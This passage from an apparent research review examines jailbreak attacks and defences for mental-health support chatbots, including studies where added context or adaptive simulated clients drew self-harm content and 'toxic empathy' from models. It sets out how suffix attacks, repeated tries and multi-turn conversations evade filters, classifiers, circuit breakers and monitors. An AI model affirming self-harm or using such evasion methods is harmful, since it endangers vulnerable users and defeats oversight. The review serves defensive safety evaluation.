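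After the added line, the share of self-harm responses in which the model offered to produce more content rose from 20% to 88% for GPT-5, from 0.6% to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 1.3% to 16% for Ash. The rates of harmful responses barely changed for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but a harmless reply that ends with such an offer may still lead to a harmful one in the next turn, which this test did not include.

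GPT-5.2 is the exception, giving fewer harmful responses and making fewer such offers after the added line. The order of the messages may help explain this. In their methods, Stamatis and colleagues say they sent the line as a second message after the model's first reply, but in a note to their results they say they appended it to the original prompt. If they sent it separately, each model was also responding to its own first answer, and a model that had already answered might have had less to add.

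Each percentage is based on 1,000 responses to only ten prompts. Ash's 10% could come entirely from one prompt, in which case more tries would not raise it, as explained earlier.

The small number of prompts also weakens the statistical tests. Stamatis and colleagues report a significant difference between Ash's 10% and GPT-5's 13% (p = 0.035), but their test treats all the responses as independent. A different set of ten prompts could easily reverse such a small gap. The difference between Ash and Kimi K2 is harder to dismiss, because Kimi K2 could only reach 58% by giving harmful responses to at least six of the ten prompts.

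Stamatis and colleagues queried Ash's rivals through programming interfaces with no system prompt, and so without any safeguards that their makers add to consumer chatbots. They also removed Ash's own safeguards, including a separate risk classifier and a banner with crisis resources. The results therefore can't show how Ash compares with ChatGPT or Gemini as people normally use them.

Slingshot AI trained Ash on psychotherapy data and experts' annotations, partly to handle suicide and self-harm risk. Ash's low rate on the original prompts suggests that a specialised model can be safer than general-purpose ones when its developer trains for safety, in contrast to several of the medical models described earlier. But Ash and the other chatbots also have different underlying models, so the test can't isolate the effect of this training. No independent group has yet repeated the comparison.

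### Why the 2025 scripts stopped working

Stamatis and colleagues also replayed the two Northeastern scripts, 100 times each, on Ash, GPT-4o and three GPT-5 models. Every model gave safe replies at least 98.9% of the time on each script. Even GPT-4o, the model behind paid ChatGPT's failures in 2025, gave unsafe replies to five of the 900 self-harm prompts.

These percentages count single replies, while the original study counted whole conversations. Over 100 conversations, each model gave 900 replies to the nine-prompt self-harm script and 1,100 to the 11-prompt suicide script. A model that gave one harmful reply in every conversation would fail every time by the 2025 standard, but would still score 89% on the self-harm script and 91% on the suicide script. The replay results are well above that level, so most conversations were safe. But GPT-5.2's 12 unsafe replies on the suicide script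 could have come from as many as 12 conversations.

The standard for a harmful reply also differed. Stamatis and colleagues' judge assessed whether each reply contained enough information to answer the user's original question. By that standard, Claude's general remarks about self-harm in 2025 might have passed.

The results for GPT-4o may also differ because Stamatis and colleagues used the API instead of the ChatGPT product, or because OpenAI changed the model in the meantime. Schoene and Canca had warned OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Anthropic before publication, so developers could have trained their models against these scripts. The replay can't show which of these explanations apply.

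An early refusal can also easily disrupt a fixed script, because the later prompts in both scripts build on information the chatbot was supposed to have given. A person would notice that the information was missing and change approach, which a script cannot do.

### Simulated clients that adapt

Two studies from 2026 replaced the script with a language model that writes each message based on the chatbot's replies so far. *Do No Harm* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) built simulated counselling clients from collections of therapy dialogues. Each client has a consistent personality, a way of speaking and a set of distorted beliefs, and hides a harmful aim in an account of its troubles. During the conversation, a second model scores possible messages, and the client sends those most likely to produce an unsafe reply.

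Xu and colleagues tried this on eight models, including two that other developers had fine-tuned for counselling, Crispers-7B and PsychoCounsel-8B. The harmful aims they tested included self-harm and suicide, disordered eating, refusing treatment, and seeking agreement with distorted beliefs. They report averages over all of these, so the rates below are not for self-harm alone.

They scored the replies in two ways. One judge sorted them into refusals, cautious answers and full acceptance. Xu and colleagues count everything except a refusal as a successful attack, which gives success rates of 67% to 88%. They also report a safety score that gives a refusal 1 point, a cautious answer 0.5 and full acceptance 0. The two figures together determine how many replies fell into each group. If A is the attack success rate and S is the safety score, then

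cautious = 2(S + A − 1) and accepted = 2 − 2S − A.

For GPT-5.1, A is 0.74 and S is 0.53, so 54% of replies were cautious and 20% fully accepted the request. The table shows the results of the same calculation for every model, which are accurate to about two percentage points because the published figures are rounded. The last column shows the share of replies that a second judge, GPT-4o, rated unsafe.

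| Model | Refused | Cautious | Accepted | Unsafe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 48% | 40% | 79% |
| Crispers-7B | 16% | 48% | 36% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 54% | 30% | 89% |
| PsychoCounsel-8B | 14% | 64% | 22% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 23% | 56% | 21% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 26% | 54% | 20% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23% | 60% | 17% | 78% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 33% | 52% | 15% | 84% |

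Cautious answers therefore make up more than half of the successful attacks on every model. Some of these may have been good counselling responses, because a chatbot that keeps talking to a distressed user and discourages harm is counted as not refusing. Treating such answers as safety failures is more appropriate in a malware benchmark than in a support setting.

GPT-4o's rates are high because it used a broader definition of harm. It marked replies as unsafe if they contained harmful information, went along with the client's aim, claimed professional authority, or showed "toxic empathy", Xu and colleagues' term for sympathy that affirms harmful behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, 57% of replies went along with the aim and 44% showed toxic empathy, while 27% contained harmful information.

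Xu and colleagues compared their simulated clients with four existing multi-turn attacks. Two of those attacks were as effective at drawing out harmful information, at 27% and 29%. The simulated clients did better mainly at eliciting toxic empathy, for which the best existing attack reached 25%. They therefore outperform the other attacks more in getting a chatbot to approve of harm than in getting instructions from it.

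Annotators with clinical experience read 48 of the conversations and agreed with GPT-4o's verdict on 42 of them. That supports the judge in general, though the interval around the 87.5% agreement rate runs from 75% to 94%. The judge for refusals has another weakness because it runs on GPT-4o-mini, the same model that guides the client during the attack. The client may therefore have learned to produce replies that this judge counts as failures.

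Xu and colleagues' results give little support for their inference that training for therapeutic empathy makes counselling models especially vulnerable. PsychoCounsel-8B had attack success rates of 86% and 88% under the two judges, almost the same as the 84% and 89% for Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model of similar size. Under each judge, the rates for both counselling models fell within the range of the other six models.

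*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher success rates, between 91% and 99.7% on eight models. A simulated client talks with the chatbot for up to ten turns, and a judge rates the worst harm from 1 to 5. A rating of 2 or higher counts as a success. If the conversation scores lower, the system uses the judge's comments to revise the client's approach and tries again, up to five times. An archive keeps the most harmful conversation for each kind of failure, which pushes the search towards failures it has not yet found.

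The seven harms in this test are abusive language, false statements, blaming the client, distorting the client's sense of reality, encouraging dependence, treating normal feelings as illness, and dismissing concerns. Self-harm is not included. Lee and colleagues combine each harm with four roles the chatbot might play, depending on whether it or the client starts the harm and how directly it takes part.

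A rating of 2 can describe a subtle failure. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the client plays down the danger of an overdose, and the chatbot asks about the feeling behind the remark without correcting it. A good counsellor would correct it, but failing to do so is very different from giving someone a method. They present this as one of the kinds of failure on which human annotators agreed least.

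The first conversation succeeded 53% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, and the rate rose above 90% when up to six conversations were allowed. Lee and colleagues credit the rise to the revisions between conversations, but some of it may come from the extra attempts themselves. More conversations also give the judge more chances to mistake a failed attempt for a success. Lee and colleagues report strong agreement between their judge and human annotators, but the same model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the client, revises its approach and judges the result.

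When Lee and colleagues removed the multi-turn interaction, the attack success rate fell from 98% to 16% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 92% to 15% on Llama-3.1-8B. They kept the harms and the judge the same, so this is good evidence that a longer conversation can get past safeguards that block a single message.

A model could refuse often and still fail this test. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a refusal rate of 86% but failed in 97% of cases. Lee and colleagues interpret such results as a failure to challenge the direction of a harmful conversation. A dismissive refusal could also count as harm, since their categories of harm include dismissing the client's concerns.

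The contrast with the near-perfect scores on the 2025 scripts is therefore smaller than it looks. In the replay, fixed prompts asked for methods, and a judge looked for a sufficient answer in each reply. In the newer tests, a client adapted to the chatbot, and the judges also counted misplaced sympathy, false reassurance or any reply short of a refusal. The same model can do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second. Nobody in these studies ran the adaptive clients on self-harm requests alone and scored the replies by the replay's standard. Doing so would show how much of the difference comes from the attack.

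### Developers' own results

Developers test their models on conversations about self-harm before release, and Anthropic has published several results for 2026 models. According to *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model responded appropriately in 94% of multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 4.6. This was the largest improvement across ten risk categories.

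The summary attributes the improvement to updated graders. These automated judges check whether the model refers users to crisis services and is clear about the role of an AI. The 30-point gain reflects a change in behaviour if Anthropic scored both models with the new graders, but some of it may come from the scoring if Anthropic used the old graders for the older model.

Newer models have not improved steadily. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's June 2026 report on that model and Mythos 5, describes some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely corrected them by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its chatbot website, and planned to address them when training later models.

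A system prompt protects only the product that uses it. A developer who builds a support chatbot on the same model through the API has to write their own, and may not know that the model needs one for this use. Anthropic runs its standard suicide and self-harm tests without the system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies, so the results are more relevant to such a developer than to a claude.ai user.

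Two later reports describe a similar effect for harmful requests in general. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic found that some multi-turn responses were longer and more detailed than desirable in harm-reduction contexts, where the aim is to make a risky behaviour less dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports undesirable responses to single harmful messages somewhat more often than with other recent Claude models. In both cases, the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved the results.

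These rates are not comparable with attack success rates. A developer testing for appropriate responses may count a missing crisis referral as a failure, whereas a jailbreak judge may accept any reply that contains no harmful information. So Opus 4.6's 36% rate of inappropriate responses doesn't mean that the model gave out self-harm methods in 36% of conversations.

### Generated suffixes in support settings

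These studies show how chatbots respond to changes of purpose, simulated clients and long conversations. None of them tests adversarial suffixes, so they can't be used to estimate how often AmpleGCG or SALSA would succeed on a self-harm request to a support chatbot.

GCG and the suffix generators trained on its output search for strings that make a model begin to comply with a request, such as one for self-harm methods. Toxic empathy and growing dependence don't stem from a request of this kind. They develop through replies that may each seem kind, and because the model never refused to give those replies, there is no refusal for a suffix to overcome.

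Someone who wants information about self-harm also has little need for a suffix generator if a plain sentence works. Adding one line of context raised Kimi K2's rate of harmful responses from 13% to 58%, without a search, a source model or any technical skill. A suffix would matter more on a model such as Ash, where the plain prompts almost always failed.

On support chatbots, as on general-purpose models, researchers would have to compare the suffix with plain repetition. At the 0.4% rate measured for Ash before the suffix was added, 100 independent requests would have a 33% chance of producing at least one harmful response. A user in a long crisis may ask the same question many times without intending an attack.

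## Detecting suffix attacks and self-harm risk

The operator of a support chatbot has two separate detection problems: recognising attack strings regardless of topic, and recognising harmful content or a person at risk regardless of wording. Suppose the charity's chatbot receives a request for a fraudulent e-mail with a gibberish suffix, followed by a plainly worded message from someone thinking about suicide. A filter for strange text would probably catch only the first message, and a suicide-risk classifier only the second.

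### Filters for improbable text

The simplest way to detect an attack string is to measure its perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text hard to predict. For a text x of n tokens,

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1})).

A perplexity filter blocks every message whose perplexity is above some threshold. If the model gives every token in a message a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, cites an earlier finding by Alon and Kamfonas that nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000.

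Some harmless messages also exceed the threshold. According to *PAPILLON* (2024), ordinary prompts with high perplexity tend to be short, while jailbreak prompts are usually long. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier that considers both length and perplexity. A support chatbot that used perplexity alone could mistake short, misspelled messages from distressed users for attacks.

A long request can also hide a suffix by lowering the message's average perplexity. If 60 tokens of ordinary text have a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 3,000, the whole message has a perplexity of only about 70. *LatentBreak* (2025) avoids this by sliding a short window along the message and using the highest perplexity found in any window. The researchers set the threshold to give a fixed rate of false alarms on harmless text, such as 0.5%. This filter cut the success rates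 of GCG and three similar attacks to nearly zero. It was much less effective against the researchers' own attack, which replaces words in the request instead of adding a suffix.

Attackers can also adapt to a filter. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) made the defender's task as simple as possible by forbidding only the word "purple". Perplexity perfectly separated ordinary suffix attacks from natural prompts, but when the researchers adapted the attack to the filter, the attack prompts had much lower perplexity than natural ones.

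Basani and Zhang found that GASP's generated suffixes had consistently low perplexity and infer that perplexity filters would miss them. *One Leak Away* tested such a filter, with a threshold of 150, and found that it did not lower the success rate of the paper's stronger transfer attack on any of eight groups of fine-tuned models. Pratap and colleagues likewise report no detections in 3,000 tests of fluent jailbreaks, though the tests all used the same 100 prompts.

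### Erasing or disturbing the suffix

Two other defences rely on a suffix attack leaving the harmful request intact. Erase-and-Check, one of the six defences in the audit by Pratap and colleagues, deletes up to d tokens from the end of a message, one at a time, and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. It blocks the message if the filter flags any of them. If the suffix has at most d tokens, one of these versions is the original request, so Erase-and-Check detects the request at least as often as the filter would without the suffix. This guarantee holds for readable suffixes as well as gibberish.

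The guarantee does not cover requests that the filter fails to recognise as harmful even without a suffix. Checking each shortened version of a harmless message also adds another chance of a false alarm. With d = 20 and a 1% false-alarm rate per version, 19% of harmless messages would be blocked if the errors were independent. The versions are nearly identical, so their errors would overlap and the real rate would be lower.

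SmoothLLM makes N copies of the message, changes random characters in each, and gets an answer to every copy. It then takes a majority vote on whether the answers are jailbroken. If α is the chance that the changes defeat the attack in one copy, the chance that the defence succeeds is

Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

With five copies, the defence has a 94% chance of success if α, the chance that a single altered copy defeats the attack, is 80%, but only a 16% chance if α is 30%. Voting therefore helps against fragile attacks, such as GCG suffixes, but lowers the defence's chance of success when most copies still jailbreak the model. Against fluent jailbreaks, Pratap and colleagues found that changing characters could raise the attack success rate. With Erase-and-Check, the attack success rate was the same however many tokens were deleted, because these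 prompts contain no separate suffix to remove.

### Input and output classifiers

A safety classifier checks a message or an answer for harmful meaning. It doesn't need to recognise the suffix, because the request before the suffix is still in plain language.

Du and colleagues compared several of these defences with their own trap adapters. The table shows their results averaged over Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B, with 100 JailbreakBench requests for each model. Probe is a faster version of GCG, Transfer is a suffix attack designed to work across models, and JSAA searches for suffixes by making random changes.

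| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Llama Guard on input | WildGuard on input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 35% | 5% | 4% | 12% | 0% |
| Probe | 30% | 6% | 4% | 9% | 0% |
| Transfer | 69% | 38% | 17% | 37% | 0.3% |
| AutoDAN | 46% | 46% | 38% | 31% | 2% |
| JSAA | 85% | 85% | 51% | 40% | 0% |
| Average delay | – | 0.1 s | 39 s | 0.4 s | 2.3 s |

The perplexity filter stopped most GCG and Probe attacks but had no effect on AutoDAN or JSAA. Its 38% average for the Transfer attack covers very different results across models. The filter reduced the attack's success from 81% to 1% on Vicuna, but only from 89% to 83% on Qwen. An operator who tested the filter only on Vicuna would have greatly overestimated its effectiveness.

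WildGuard did far better than Llama Guard, which let through about half of the successful attacks. GuardReasoner, a classifier that reasons before giving a verdict, did about as well as WildGuard but took more than ten seconds per message. WildGuard and GuardReasoner were also effective when they checked the answers instead of the requests, with average attack success rates of about 1%.

These figures count only the attacks that each classifier misses. A classifier that blocked every message would score zero, so comparing them also requires the share of harmless requests each one blocks, which the published table does not include. Du and colleagues describe adaptive attacks only on their own defence, but an attacker who knew of WildGuard could look for suffixes that fool both WildGuard and the chatbot.

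A classifier's results on one attack are a poor guide to its results on another. Llama Guard caught nearly all of AdvPrompter's prompts in Xin and colleagues' tests, but it missed many of the prompts in Du and colleagues' tests. Results may also differ by subject. Du and colleagues average over all requests, so readers cannot tell from their figures whether WildGuard recognises self-harm as reliably as fraud. JailbreakBench has only about ten requests per category, and even if a classifier caught all ten, the 95% interval for its miss rate would extend to 28%.

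Output classifiers matter especially in support settings. If a user describes feeling worthless and the chatbot agrees that self-harm makes sense, the harm comes from the chatbot's answer. An input filter that blocked the user's message would only deny them help.

### Circuit breakers

Some defences change the model itself. Circuit breakers train it to redirect the internal activations that accompany harmful content, so that it cannot continue a harmful answer even after a suffix has made it start one. This defence doesn't depend on how the prompt looks.

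Kumar and colleagues found that AmpleGCG-Plus got past circuit breakers on 10 of 520 AdvBench requests. They found 65 suffixes that worked on those 10, or roughly one success in 1,600 tries across all 520 requests. Of these suffixes, 43 were not in the generator's training data. Kumar and colleagues suggest that new suffixes may produce harmful activations unlike those the defence was trained on, although the other 22 were in the generator's training data.

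Other attacks succeeded much more often. In *One Leak Away*, circuit breakers reduced the average transfer rate of the stronger attack from 76% to 59%, and Huang and colleagues' IRIS suffixes jailbroke a Llama-3 model with this kind of defence on most AdvBench requests. The low success rate of AmpleGCG-Plus therefore shows resistance only to that generator's suffixes.

According to Kumar and colleagues, defences added after safety training, including circuit breakers, often reduce a model's usefulness too much for practical use. The loss could be greater for a support chatbot than for a general assistant. If a model's activations when discussing self-harm resemble those when encouraging it, circuit breakers could also disrupt supportive answers.

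### Trap adapters

The trap adapters of Du and colleagues exploit Liao and Sun's finding that a suffix can have a low loss and still fail. A defender can deliberately create such suffixes for a search to find. Du and colleagues choose 100 trap tokens that are rare in ordinary text. They then train a small adapter with four aims:

- A suffix containing a trap token should have a lower loss than a similar suffix without one, so that the search prefers it.
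- The loss of trap suffixes should nevertheless stay high enough that they rarely produce a harmful answer.
- The gradients should point towards trap tokens, so that GCG selects them as replacements.
- After a trap suffix, the model should prefer a harmless answer that contains no refusal.

The last aim is to mislead attacks that stop once a response contains no refusal phrase. With the adapters, all of AutoDAN's recorded successes on Qwen and Llama-3 were false, as were 96% of those on Vicuna. A fifth component of the training preserves the model's performance on ordinary instructions.

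The adapters also help the defender trace successful attacks. Du and colleagues count an attack as traced if the prompt contains at least one trap token. But in a sample of ordinary instructions, at least 10% of the texts also contained trap tokens under Vicuna's tokenizer. An operator could use a trace to investigate a jailbreak after it occurs, but blocking every prompt with a trap token would affect many ordinary users.

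Du and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew all the trap tokens and avoided them. GCG then succeeded on none of 25 requests on Qwen, and searching for up to 4,000 steps did not help. The 95% interval for this success rate is 0% to 13%. Another test on 25 requests had a success rate of only 16% without any defence, so these small samples can't show how much protection remains against such an attacker.

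The adapters had mixed effects on ordinary ability. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they lowered Qwen's score from 71.8% to 70.2%, Llama-3's from 64.7% to 64.0% and Vicuna's from 54.6% to 50.4%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Qwen lost four points while Llama-3 gained six. Vicuna rose from 9% to 26%, but its original score was well below what guessing among four answers would give, and probably reflects a problem with the answer format. None of these tests measures whether the model refuses harmless requests more often or responds less well to a distressed user.

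The defence targets attacks that search on the protected model. A trained suffix generator sends its suffixes to the target without searching. Du and colleagues counted no successes on the adapted models for suffixes optimised on the original ones, but these suffixes came from the Transfer attack, so those generated by AmpleGCG or SALSA might behave differently.

### PGP-Guard

PGP-Guard, the secret-key defence from *One Leak Away*, is designed to stop suffixes from transferring between a public model and a private version fine-tuned from it. Before fine-tuning, the developer reorders the hidden units in each layer's feed-forward network. The developer also multiplies some attention weights by random factors and divides the matching weights by the same factors, which cancel out just as 3a × b/3 equals ab. Neither operation changes the model's output. The key records the order and the factors.

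The rearranged model gives the same output as the public one, so a suffix that works on the public model works equally well on the rearranged one until fine-tuning starts. The protection must therefore come from fine-tuning that follows a different path. Reordering the units should not change the path, since standard training treats all units alike. Scaling can change it, because an update of a given size affects a rescaled weight differently. If this explanation is correct, most of the benefit comes from the scaling, and testing each operation separately would confirm it.

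PGP-Guard reduced the average transfer rate of the stronger attack to 26%, compared with 59% for circuit breakers. The researchers also tried guessing the key by making ten random guesses for each of three source models, fine-tuning a model from each guess and keeping the best result. This gave an average transfer rate of 30%, compared with 25% for the ordinary attack on the same models. Each guess took about 12 hours of GPU time. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who obtained the protected model's weights could estimate the key more directly.

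PGP-Guard's measured effects on maths and programming performance were small. On Llama-2-7B, accuracy on school maths problems was 29.3% with the defence and 28.3% without it. The share of generated Python code with valid syntax fell from 83% to 80% in one programming test and from 100% to 96% in another. A developer can also combine PGP-Guard with input and output filters, since it adds nothing to the running system.

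### Monitoring repeated attempts

Defenders also benefit when an attack needs many tries, because even a detector that misses most individual prompts can expose the attack. If the detector flags each try independently with probability q, it misses all N tries with probability (1 − q)^N. With q = 10%, it misses a single try 90% of the time, but it misses all of 25 tries only about 7% of the time.

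Suppose that the operator blocks any flagged try and immediately closes the account. Let p be the chance that an unblocked try succeeds. The attacker's chance of succeeding before the account is closed, with no limit on the number of tries, is

p(1 − q) / [1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)].

SALSA succeeded on about 5% of single tries on Llama-2-13b-chat. If the detector flags 10% of tries (q = 10%), the formula gives such an attack a 31% chance of success, compared with 99% for 100 tries without monitoring. With q = 1%, the chance rises to 83%. An attack that works on half of single tries would have an 82% chance even with q = 10%. Success on the first few tries is therefore a better measure of the threat to a monitored system than ASR@100.

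Closing an account after one flag would also punish ordinary users. If the detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, about 10% of users who send 100 messages will be flagged at least once. Requiring three flags would reduce the share of these users who lose their accounts to about 0.015%, assuming independent errors. At q = 10%, the three-flag rule still catches 99.8% of attackers who make 100 tries, but it is much less effective against few-attempt attacks, catching only 46% of attackers who make 25 tries.

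Tries are unlikely to be fully independent. A generator's suffixes resemble one another, so a filter that misses one may miss most of them. Suppose a detector flags 20% of tries by half of all attackers and none by the other half. It still flags 10% of tries on average, but an attacker's chance of escaping notice over 25 tries is 50%, instead of the 7% expected if tries were independent. More tries barely reduce the 50% figure, because the detector never flags the second group.

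Similarity between attempts can also help a defender who compares messages. A hundred copies of one request with different endings look suspicious even if each passes the filter on its own. An operator would need to keep some record of earlier messages and link those from the same person. Monitoring by account misses that link when the attempts come from several accounts, and it offers no protection when someone runs an open model on their own computer.

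The audit by Pratap and colleagues included a monitor that accumulates evidence over a conversation. They used a standard rule called CUSUM. For turn i, let ℓ_i be the logarithm of how much more likely the turn's harmfulness score is in a harmful conversation than in a harmless one. The running total is

G_i = max(0, G_{i−1} + ℓ_i),

and the monitor stops the conversation when G reaches a threshold. For example, if a suspicious turn adds 1, a harmless one subtracts 0.5 and the threshold is 3, three suspicious turns in a row stop the conversation. Because the total cannot fall below zero, a long harmless opening does not earn the user credit for later.

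This monitor missed 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks. Pratap and colleagues attribute this to attacks that split a harmful goal into questions that each look innocent, so the total hardly rises. The same rule might more easily detect a suffix attack repeated over many turns, because the harmful request appears in full each time. However, the audit used fluent jailbreaks, so its results do not settle this.

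Closing an account is also a poor response for a support chatbot, because it could cut off a person in crisis who keeps asking the same question.

### The audit of Ash conversations

To recognise people at risk, a system has to interpret what they say about themselves, which is often indirect. Stamatis and colleagues examined how well Ash, the mental health chatbot described earlier, did this in 20,000 real conversations, drawn at random in equal numbers from September and December 2025.

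Ash has two layers of protection. The conversational model can detect risk itself and refer the user to a crisis service. A separate classifier checks the user's messages and has no access to the model's answers or internal state. Its first stage flags anything that might indicate suicide or self-injury, and a slower language model then checks the flagged messages. If this second stage confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the model's replies more closely for up to five turns. The banner appears even if the conversational model has not detected any risk.

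For the audit, a language model that was not part of the deployed product checked every conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Clinicians then reviewed the conversations that this model had flagged and Ash's classifier had missed.

| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the audit's judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
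| Also detected by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Risk confirmed by clinicians | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The number of flags fell in December mainly because the researchers raised the threshold. In September, one positive reading out of four was enough to flag a conversation, which gave the clinicians too many false alarms to review. In December, the judge had to flag a conversation at least three times.

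The classifier missed 80 conversations in which clinicians confirmed a risk, but the conversational model provided crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three concerned self-injury, not suicide. In one, the user used an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the conversation. In another, the user promised to contact someone, but Ash gave no hotline until two conversations later. In the third, Ash calmed the user but gave no crisis resources, though it had given them seven days earlier and gave them again three days later. That user later reported that the urge to self-harm had passed.

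Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations the judge flagged. But clinicians found no risk in 264 of those 800, so the denominator includes many conversations that needed no crisis resources. The conversational model failed in 3 of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, or about 4%, with an interval from 1% to 10%.

The audit also gives an upper limit on the classifier's detection rate. Clinicians did not review the 456 conversations that both the judge and the classifier had flagged. Even if all of them involved a real risk, the classifier found at most 456 of 536 cases, or 85%, among the conversations flagged by the judge. If only half did, it found 74%. A support chatbot that relied on a similar classifier without a second layer would therefore have missed a substantial share of users at risk.

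The two layers can fail on different messages. One user had explained a private code of symbols and colours for self-harm and levels of risk. When the user later used only the code, with no explicit reference to self-harm, the classifier did not respond, but the conversational model interpreted the message from its context and provided crisis resources.

The audit covered ordinary users who had agreed to share their conversations for research. It did not include people trying to defeat the safeguards, so it cannot show how the classifier would handle a suffix or an invented reason for a request.

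### False alarms when risk is rare

The researchers also gave clinicians 600 conversations chosen at random from the 20,000, without showing them the judge's or classifier's results. The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six. The audit's judge flagged all six, along with five of the other 594. These results apply to that judge, not to the classifier built into Ash.

The judge therefore had a false-alarm rate of only 0.8%, but its precision, the share of flagged conversations that involved a real risk, was just 6/11, or 55%. Harmless conversations greatly outnumber risky ones, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

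If π is the share of conversations that involve a risk, s the share of those that the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate on the rest, then

precision = sπ / [sπ + f(1 − π)].

The table applies the judge's measured rates, s = 100% and f = 0.84%, to services with different levels of risk.

| Share of conversations with a risk | True cases per 100,000 | False alarms per 100,000 | Precision |
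|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | about 760 | 93% |
| 1% | 1,000 | about 830 | 55% |
| 0.1% | 100 | about 840 | 11% |

A detector that works acceptably on a crisis service could therefore produce mostly false alarms on a general-purpose assistant. These values are only illustrations, because with six true cases the interval for the judge's detection rate runs from 54% to 100%, and users of another service may express themselves differently.

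Ash's two-stage design is one way to manage false alarms. Suppose that 1% of conversations involve a risk, and the first stage flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. Only 16% of the flagged conversations would involve a risk. If the second stage keeps 95% of the true cases and 5% of the false alarms, that share rises to 78%, and the system still finds 90% of the conversations that involve a risk. This assumes that the two stages make independent errors. If both misclassify the same expressions, the second stage removes fewer false alarms.

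The small number of true cases also limits what the random sample shows about missed risks. Ash's conversational model gave crisis resources in all six cases, and Stamatis and colleagues calculate from this, with 95% confidence, that failures occur in at most 0.5% of all conversations. But only 1% of the sampled conversations involved a risk, so a failure rate of 0.5% over all conversations could mean that half of the people at risk received no crisis resources. The three failures in the larger audit suggest that the true rate is much lower, but the random sample alone cannot establish this.

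The same arithmetic applies to attack detectors. If one message in 10,000 contains an adversarial suffix, a perplexity filter with a 0.5% false-alarm rate will be wrong about at least 98% of the messages it flags, even if it catches every attack.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the system responds to an alarm. Showing someone an unnecessary helpline banner does little harm, so an operator can accept many false alarms to miss fewer people at risk. Wrongly blocking a message or closing an account does much more harm. A self-harm request with an adversarial suffix may trigger both the suffix detector and the self-harm detector. A support chatbot then has to withhold the harmful information but still offer help, because the sender may be at risk.
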